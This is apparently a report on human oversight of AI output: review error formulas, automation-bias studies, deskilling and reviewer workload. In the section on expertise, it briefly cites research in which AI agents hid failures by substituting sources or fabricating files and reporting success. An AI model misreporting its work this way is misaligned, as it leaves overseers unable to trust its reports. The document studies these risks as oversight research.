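The left term counts errors the reviewer misses, and the right term counts correct outputs she makes wrong. With *e* = 5%, *h* = 60% and *f* = 1%, she misses errors in 2% of all outputs and introduces errors into another 0.95%. *R* is therefore 2.95%, so review cuts the error rate by about two-fifths.

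With a better system, review can instead increase the error rate. If *e* = 1%, *h* = 40% and *f* = 1%, *R* is 0.6% + 0.99% = 1.59%, which is over 50% higher than the error rate without review. Even with a hit rate of 60%, *R* would be 1.39%.

Review helps only if *R* < *e*, which requires *h*/*f* to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, its reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A lower ratio is enough if a missed error does more harm than a false override. In the 1% example, review breaks even when a missed error does about two and a half times as much harm as a false override, and many errors in safety-critical work do far more harm than that.

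The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch, which is optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had favourable attitudes to AI.

A reviewer's hit rate also depends on how long she spends checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. A reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including time lost to errors downstream, should stop checking altogether once the AI's error rate falls below *κ*/(*c* − *r*), where *c* is the number of minutes lost to an error that gets through and *r* is the number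 spent repairing one she finds. With *κ* = 5, *r* = 10 and *c* = 600, the limit is about 0.85%.

Above that limit, the model predicts that the same 0.85% of outputs go out wrong however good the AI is, because the reviewer, without becoming careless, spends less time checking as the AI improves. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, she checks for about nine minutes and catches 83% of its errors. At 1%, she checks for less than a minute and catches 15%. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which is not direct evidence about people, and the model leaves out false overrides.

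### The heart-sound study

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system that has worked well starts to fail. They told 48 participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with an AI recommendation for each sound. The researchers edited the recommendations so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

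Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the opening block to 58% in the last. In the opening block, a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, so human involvement nearly doubled the error rate, from 10% to about 19%. The formula then gives a false override rate of at least 9.5%, and up to 21% if participants caught all the AI's errors. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every correct classification was a caught error and the hit rate was 58%. Half the recordings were abnormal, and random guessing would have caught 50% of the errors.

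The participants could distinguish the sounds more accurately than that unaided. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, they performed better with the AI than the AI did alone, but worse than they did unaided, so some participants must have changed right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their unaided judgement declined even though their accuracy had not, and it declined faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

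Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Most people who had rejected more than half of the last ten recommendations did not conclude that the system was broken, which matters if an organisation relies on the same people to decide when to halt it. A safety officer counting overrides would have seen the failure at once.

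The study has clear limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of participants. Experience made no difference to the results, but the sample included only 11 experienced doctors, too few to be confident of this. The task was a single listening test without a patient, and the blocks always came in the same order. The last block combined two faults, so their effects can't be separated. Real systems also rarely fall from 90% to zero in 40 cases. A slower decline would produce fewer errors but give reviewers more time to notice them.

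### Wrong drafts, scores and scans

Checking a drafted text is closer to a sustainability team's work than classifying a sound is. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt with the errors insufficiently. If that range covers the four drafts separately, 25% to 35% of physicians dealt adequately with each error. Several physicians must therefore have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, so an organisation that counts edits as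 proof of review would have overestimated how many errors its reviewers caught.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied people who score work against set criteria, as bid evaluators do. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in front of them. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these passed a check that a viewer could verify the error from the video. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

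The experts recognised 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that experts do not accept AI output blindly. But the two rates give a *d′* of only about 1.1, less than half of what the favourable 5% example above assumes. Overriding every score they objected to would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Objecting less readily would have spared more correct scores but missed more errors. At a *d′* of 1.1, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 1% of correct scores catches only about 12% of the wrong ones.

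The largest drops in accuracy come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product was fictional and was wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start, so these results do not transfer directly to a real product.

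The harm was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups. Wrong AI output can still mislead doctors who are trained to use AI. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial to test how AI-trained physicians in Pakistan use ChatGPT for diagnosis. The physicians showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

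Some reviewers disregard AI output that is correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, the AI identified every severe case of this dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. The cardiologists changed their reporting little when they had the AI's help, and the most experienced changed least. Experience, which helped radiologists resist bad advice in the mammogram study, seems to have made these cardiologists less receptive to good advice. A manager who picks the most senior person as reviewer may therefore catch more AI errors but also have more correct AI outputs overridden.

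*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical language model called AMIE, reports a more encouraging result. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of the model's responses. They identified most hallucinations, and the model and cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were obvious once a doctor checked the record, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a scan finding that nobody had written down. The evidence of these errors was available and much easier to interpret than a faint heart murmur.

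### People and AI against either alone

The standard reference before most of these experiments was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A hospital could therefore find from the same data that its doctors do better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

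The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds on their own and 90% with the AI. They were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

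In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. With this feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, and without it, slightly worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero.

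This is a reasonable objection to the more pessimistic readings of the meta-analysis, but it is less reassuring for employers than it might seem, because many workplaces give reviewers as little feedback as the experiments that Berger and colleagues criticise. A reviewer who approves a wrong emissions figure may never find out, and an official who accepts a wrong bid score finds out only if the losing bidder complains.

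### Whether the proposed remedies work

The most popular remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned the order and found no overall benefit. In the last block, the group that had judged independently caught 52% of the errors, and the group that saw the AI first caught 65%. Comparisons between other studies make the remedy look promising, but they are weaker evidence because the studies used different tasks and people. Participants in the radiography study answered before they saw the AI's feedback, and their losses were small. In an identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also committed to an answer before they saw AI advice, and they switched to a wrong answer at a rate of only 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

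The weak point is probably that participants could revise their original judgements. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent judgements from people and AI reliably gives better results than either alone. An organisation could therefore keep the reviewer's original judgement and send every disagreement with the AI to another person. This takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole task each time, but it may also help preserve skills.

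Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without AI explanations. Berger and colleagues found that results differed depending on whether people also got feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they tended to do better, by 0.30, though this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its range of uncertainty includes zero. The likely reason for the difference is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive until the reader learns from experience when to discount it. The evidence is only correlational, since none of the experiments varied whether people got feedback.

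Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of displaying the AI's confidence. In signal detection terms, a confidence score raises the reviewer's sensitivity only if scores are lower when the system is wrong. A high score on a wrong output gives the reviewer a reason to approve it. General warnings may not be much more effective. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

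Seeded errors are known mistakes that a manager slips into the outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes this test for any executive who reports human oversight as a control. Seeding is useful because real errors are too rare to measure a reviewer's catch rate quickly. If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, an audit of 1,000 outputs turns up about ten errors, and a reviewer who caught six of them could have a true catch rate between 26% and 88%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100 seeded errors, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%.

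There seems to be no trial of whether seeding makes people who review AI output more vigilant. Lijo notes that seeded defects can overstate detection, which is plausible because an invented mistake may stand out more than one the AI would make. Seeds also make errors more common than normal, which gives reviewers more reason to look for them. Seeding does not measure false overrides, so somebody also has to check a sample of the outputs that reviewers changed. The organisation must remove every seed before publication, or it will publish errors that it added.

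Trials of adding a second human reviewer for AI output also seem to be rare, but the formula shows that the effect depends on how disagreements between the two reviewers are resolved. The table gives the residual error rate if both reviewers are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | AI wrong in 5% of cases; each reviewer catches 60% and spoils 1% | AI wrong in 1% of cases; each reviewer catches 40% and spoils 1% |
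|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.00% | 1.00% |
| One reviewer | 2.95% | 1.59% |
| Two reviewers, either may override | 2.69% | 2.33% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 3.21% | 0.85% |

If either reviewer can override the AI, adding a second reviewer helps the weaker system little and makes the better one worse, because false overrides accumulate. Under the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification, either person can block a match, which makes sense where a false match is much worse than a missed one. If both reviewers must agree to an override, review does lower the better system's error rate. The second reviewer adds little work, because they only need to check the outputs the first wants to change, about 14 in 1,000 in this example.

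Two reviewers are unlikely to catch errors independently of each other. People who see the same wrong suggestion are likely to miss the same error, and a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved something may check it less carefully. Adding a second reviewer probably helps more if one of the two does not see the AI's output.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Reviewers may catch more or fewer errors in experiments than in daily work. Participants know that researchers are watching, they are fresh, and they see an error every few cases, all of which may help them catch more. But they often lack the patient's history or a colleague to ask, and nobody is harmed if they are wrong, so they may also catch fewer. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and people researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI in practice.

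Records from real clinics suggest that staff do not simply send whatever the AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff did not necessarily judge the unused drafts to be faulty. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and that clinicians almost always had to edit a draft before sending it.

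In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. The trial doesn't show how often doctors caught errors, because the researchers did not count how many wrong statements the doctors saw or how many they missed. Doctors can reword an entire draft without correcting its mistakes, as some of the physicians in the message simulation evidently did.

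The AI's error rate may not carry over either. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with a live AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and decisions about biopsies did not improve. Five patients is a very small sample, but a buyer who takes *e* from a vendor's brochure and *h* from a published experiment could still easily fail to meet the break-even condition.

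Organisations can measure both in their own work. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The method would work equally well for bid scores. It requires someone to check a random sample of outputs afterwards to establish which were wrong. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because an error missed by both the AI and the reviewer does not appear in the record of overrides.

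## What overseers must know and how they keep the skill

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what she knows. She must know the domain well enough to recognise a right answer, the ways the AI system tends to fail, and the organisation, including whom to call and what she has the authority to stop. A reviewer can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and each gap lets through a different kind of error.

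Suppose an AI-drafted report gives a factory's location-based electricity emissions as zero because the factory buys certified renewable power. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid and excludes such contracts, so the figure is almost certainly wrong. A reviewer who lacks domain knowledge sees a clear sentence about a genuine certificate and approves it.

Domain knowledge does not help with every error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Some agents hid a failure by replacing a source they could not reach or by fabricating a file. An agent that collects electricity bills from twelve sites might fail to open one, insert an estimate and report that it has all twelve. An energy expert could easily accept the estimate if it looks plausible. To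 catch it, she has to know that a missing bill may not produce an error message, and open the bills herself.

Overseers who lack organisational knowledge can spot an error and still fail to stop it affecting other cases. For example, a bid evaluator notices that the scoring tool has read a monthly price as a yearly one, and she corrects the score. The tool has made the same mistake in bids her colleagues are evaluating, but she doesn't know who can suspend it, so those scores remain uncorrected.

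An hour's briefing and a list of names can close that last gap. Knowledge of the AI system takes longer to acquire and may go out of date whenever the vendor changes the model. Domain knowledge takes years to acquire and is the kind most at risk from AI, because people gain it by doing the work that the AI now does.

### Domain experts and trained monitors

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* names two kinds of candidate for the overseer role, people who know the work and people trained to detect AI failures. An expert in the work can tell that a particular diagnosis is wrong. Someone trained only to detect failures may notice that overrides have doubled in a week or that one region's data never arrived, even though they can't judge the diagnosis. Most participants in the heart-sound study missed the malfunction, which someone with no medical training could have spotted by counting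 rejected recommendations.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, questions whether an unskilled person can monitor at all. In a complex process, the monitor has to know how the process should behave at each stage, which takes special training or special displays. A monitor who spots trouble may call a more experienced colleague, but that colleague may be out of practice. Bainbridge also argues that if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, even an expert monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has no sound basis for that judgement.

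Experts have weaknesses too. They tend to redo the whole task, as seen in the workshops described below, and their expertise may cover less than their job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced software developer who relies too much on an AI agent when writing in an unfamiliar programming language. No trial seems to have compared experts and trained monitors on the same system. The two groups are likely to miss different things, so it is probably safer to have experts judge individual cases while a monitor watches the totals.

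### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation failed. She argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over.

Her argument starts with manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, whereas inexperienced operators overshoot and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so operators who have spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again. If the output starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy.

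Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. They also need to understand its current state, which takes time. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this understanding, yet needs more skill than in ordinary operation because a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong.

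Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene. That investment could reduce the savings for organisations that bought a system to cut staff costs.

Only the part of Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies to desk work. A bid evaluator doesn't need fine timing, but she does need to know what a realistic price looks like, which she learns by scoring bids. Bainbridge relied mainly on plant experience and a few studies, and did not measure any decline over time. She did explain why a decline might stay hidden at first. Former manual operators monitored the early automated plants, and later generations would not have their skills. By the same reasoning, a company that introduces AI today with experienced reviewers could see good results for years and learn little about how well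 their successors will do.

### What happened to colonoscopists in Poland

Direct measurements of lost skill are scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after working with it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for finding polyps in late 2021. The tool was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place.

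They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

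The result calls for caution because nobody assigned doctors or centres at random to receive the AI, and the season and the mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. The additional patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. Much of the drop also came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the decline among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

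Even if the drop is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other influences on skill by arguing that experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period. By the same argument, it is hard to believe that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgot in three months how to find a polyp. They also suggest, more plausibly, that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. The difference affects the remedy, because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully needs something other than retraining.

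Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which shares its title with the study it discusses. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, such as to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues treat the Polish results as a sign that reallocation is already happening, but the study shows only a loss, since it did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

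Other studies found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes research by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at one centre for three years and over 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not get worse after the tool was introduced. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study covered a longer period than the Polish one, but the research team included developers of the AI system. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) also mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The evidence as a whole does not establish that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy, and it is even weaker evidence of an effect on scoring bids or checking emissions.

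A manager who compares staff with and without AI only after the rollout risks crediting the system with repairing a loss that it caused. In the Polish study, after the tool was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so the tool seemed to help. But the rate before anyone had the tool was 28.4%, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance.

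### AI agents and the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They put their thesis in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer."

The person who uses an agent usually also has to oversee it. She approves its steps while trying to finish her own work, and the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for approval tire her, so she begins to take shortcuts. She also gets less practice in looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, which makes her next review worse. Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's argument. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

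This position paper presents no new data, and its evidence varies in strength. It describes the shortcuts well. Experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. It includes users' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who were using AI to write essays, rather than overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately focus on people who both use and oversee AI, but their slogan is broader and may not hold for a reviewer who spends half the week doing the same work unaided. They present the training loop as a hypothesis, calling it "potential".

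Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is persuasive. The second is less so, because adaptation depends on feedback as well as time, and an employer can provide feedback. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that the same tired person has to read them. They also reject the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated such systems.

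The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and breaks. They would also plant known errors in an agent's output and send reviewers who miss them for a rest or retraining. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. An organisation can meet part of her objection by promptly telling reviewers which errors it planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

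### When AI does the juniors' work

The studies of experienced doctors cannot show what happens to people who never learned to work without AI. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to wait for the AI's markings and never develop their own systematic search. They recommend periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence.

The little evidence on trainees is more favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI. Those who trained with it did better on quality measures, but six people are too few to settle the matter. An endoscopy trainee also still guides the instrument and inspects the bowel while the AI marks suspicious spots, whereas a junior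 analyst whose software drafts the entire disclosure may have no part of the drafting left to practise.

Organisations could keep some of that practice by having juniors do a share of cases themselves before they see the AI's version. An expert would then give them feedback on the differences between the two. The organisation would also get a judgement that the AI had not influenced. However, it would pay for some work twice, which a manager who introduced AI to save junior hours is likely to resist.

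### The design of the job

A skilled reviewer can still do poor work in a badly designed job. In the 2025 workshops behind *Design Considerations*, 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, although their task was to oversee the system. They found this inefficient, and some felt bored, stressed or useless.

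After reflecting, the groups preferred to focus on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed. A participant who aimed to keep students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the rest of the group. The participants wanted a clear role, insight into the system, a meaningful contribution and contact with other people. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, and one separated finding errors from fixing them.

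These ideas suit work where the reviewer may check only a sample, but not a tender in which an official must approve every score. Their effect on accuracy is unknown, because the workshops studied people's experiences and wishes rather than their performance. The groups also considered checking whatever was quickest or most fun, which would make the job more pleasant but leave the hard cases unchecked.

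*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of a real oversight job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and its 159 student users. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They found it repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything.

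In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what tutors had said. Tutors most valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But tutors still doubted whether their work mattered, because a single update could not show them a continuing effect.

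Another of their problems, which no screen could fix, was that nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in the organisation has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. For sustainability or procurement teams, this means deciding what counts as an error before asking reviewers to look for any.

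The study is suggestive at best, because it covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface. It shows what made the work more bearable but did not test whether the tutors caught more faults. Some tutors liked the job because they learned from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from a system may come to depend on it for the judgements they need to assess it, a risk that matters for juniors.

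### Practice, simulators and training

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Research she cites found that simple pictures are enough to teach people to recognise some faults that show on a steady control panel. To learn to spot changes over time, people need a simulator that shows those changes. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

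Desk reviewers can practice on a simple folder of old cases with known answers. The folder has to include plausible errors of the kind the AI makes, or reviewers will learn to catch only obvious ones. General instruction in AI is no substitute for this practice, since physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still showed automation bias when ChatGPT was wrong.

Doctors and researchers most often recommend working without AI from time to time to keep the skill, but the Polish study gives reason to doubt that this is enough. After the doctors started using AI, they still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, which is far more unaided practice than most employers would allow. Their detection rate in those procedures was still lower than before. If AI caused that decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses a polyp usually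 doesn't find out. Unaided practice may therefore work better on cases where someone can tell the reviewer afterwards what she missed.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A procurement office could do the same by having evaluators score a few old bids without AI twice a year. If those scores drift from the agreed ones, the office learns that its evaluators are losing skill before it has to rely on them to catch a serious error.

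## Time pressure and the volume of review

Even a skilled reviewer misses errors when she is short of time. In a live process, such as a machine moving towards a wall, she has seconds to prevent damage. At a desk, no single output is that urgent, but there may be more outputs than she can check before a deadline. Hiring more reviewers helps with the desk work but does little for the live process, where slowing the machine or making it stop faster is more useful.

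### Seconds to act

Manheim and Homewood's condition for preventing harm compares the person's response time with the time the harm needs to occur. It helps to count deciding separately from understanding, because someone who has understood a fault may still hesitate to stop an expensive process. The time budget is then

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

Suppose an AI-controlled crane drifts towards a wall and will hit it in eight seconds. The operator needs, on average, two seconds to notice, two to understand, one to decide and one to press the button that stops the crane. The average response takes six seconds in total, but if response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, the operator is too late about one time in six. Anyone who sets a time budget should therefore base it on slow responses, including those of an operator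 who was looking elsewhere when the drift began.

The organisation can also lengthen *t*(harm) by running the crane more slowly or by making the system wait. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms for AI agents that pause before a consequential action and resume only after a person has made an explicit, recorded decision. On Amazon's platform, the person can confirm the action or take back control to change its details. The pause removes the time limit on the reviewer's decision, but if enough actions are paused, they form a queue.

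### How many reviewers the work needs

The number of people needed to review a steady stream of outputs is

*N* = (outputs per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × share of time reviewers can be busy)

If an AI system produces 500 outputs an hour and people review 10% of them at 3 minutes each, the reviews take 150 minutes of work every hour. Reviewers who can be busy 70% of the time each have 42 minutes an hour, so *N* is 150 ÷ 42, or about 3.6, and the organisation needs four people. It would need 36 to review every output.

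The minutes per review should include all the work a review leads to, such as finding the source document, correcting the output and arguing with a colleague about it. An organisation that times only the approvals that raise no problems will hire too few reviewers.

### Why queues grow near full capacity

Planning for reviewers to be busy only 70% of the time looks wasteful until one calculates how long the outputs would otherwise wait. The simplest model has a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long). Nothing leaves the queue without review, and the process has run long enough to settle. The mean wait before a review begins is then

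*W* = *m* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

where *m* is the average review time and *ρ* is the load, or the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table uses an average of three minutes. Its last column gives the average time the reviewer needs to work off ten unexpected extra items.

| Load | Mean wait | Time to work off ten extra items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| 70% | 7 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
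| 80% | 12 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 10 hours |

At 95% load, the reviewer has three spare minutes an hour, so half an hour of extra work takes ten hours to clear, and more will probably arrive in the meantime. Idle minutes from a quiet morning don't help, because they have already passed. At 100% load, she has no spare time to catch up, and the queue never settles at a stable length.

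Waits in real offices can be shorter or longer than these assumptions imply. They would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes, and they are longer if outputs arrive in batches, as when somebody runs the tool overnight. Waits are also much shorter when several people share one queue than when one person works alone. In the example with 500 outputs an hour, four reviewers would be busy 62.5% of the time and the mean wait would be about 40 seconds. If one of them is ill, the mean wait rises to just over four minutes.

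### When reviewers hurry

The least realistic assumption is that reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue gets. If a reviewer at 95% load cuts each review from three minutes to two, her load falls to 63% and the mean wait drops from 57 minutes to about three and a half. But in Lijo's search model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, her chance of catching one falls from 45% to 33%. Her manager can see that the queue has gone but has no way of seeing the extra errors she misses.

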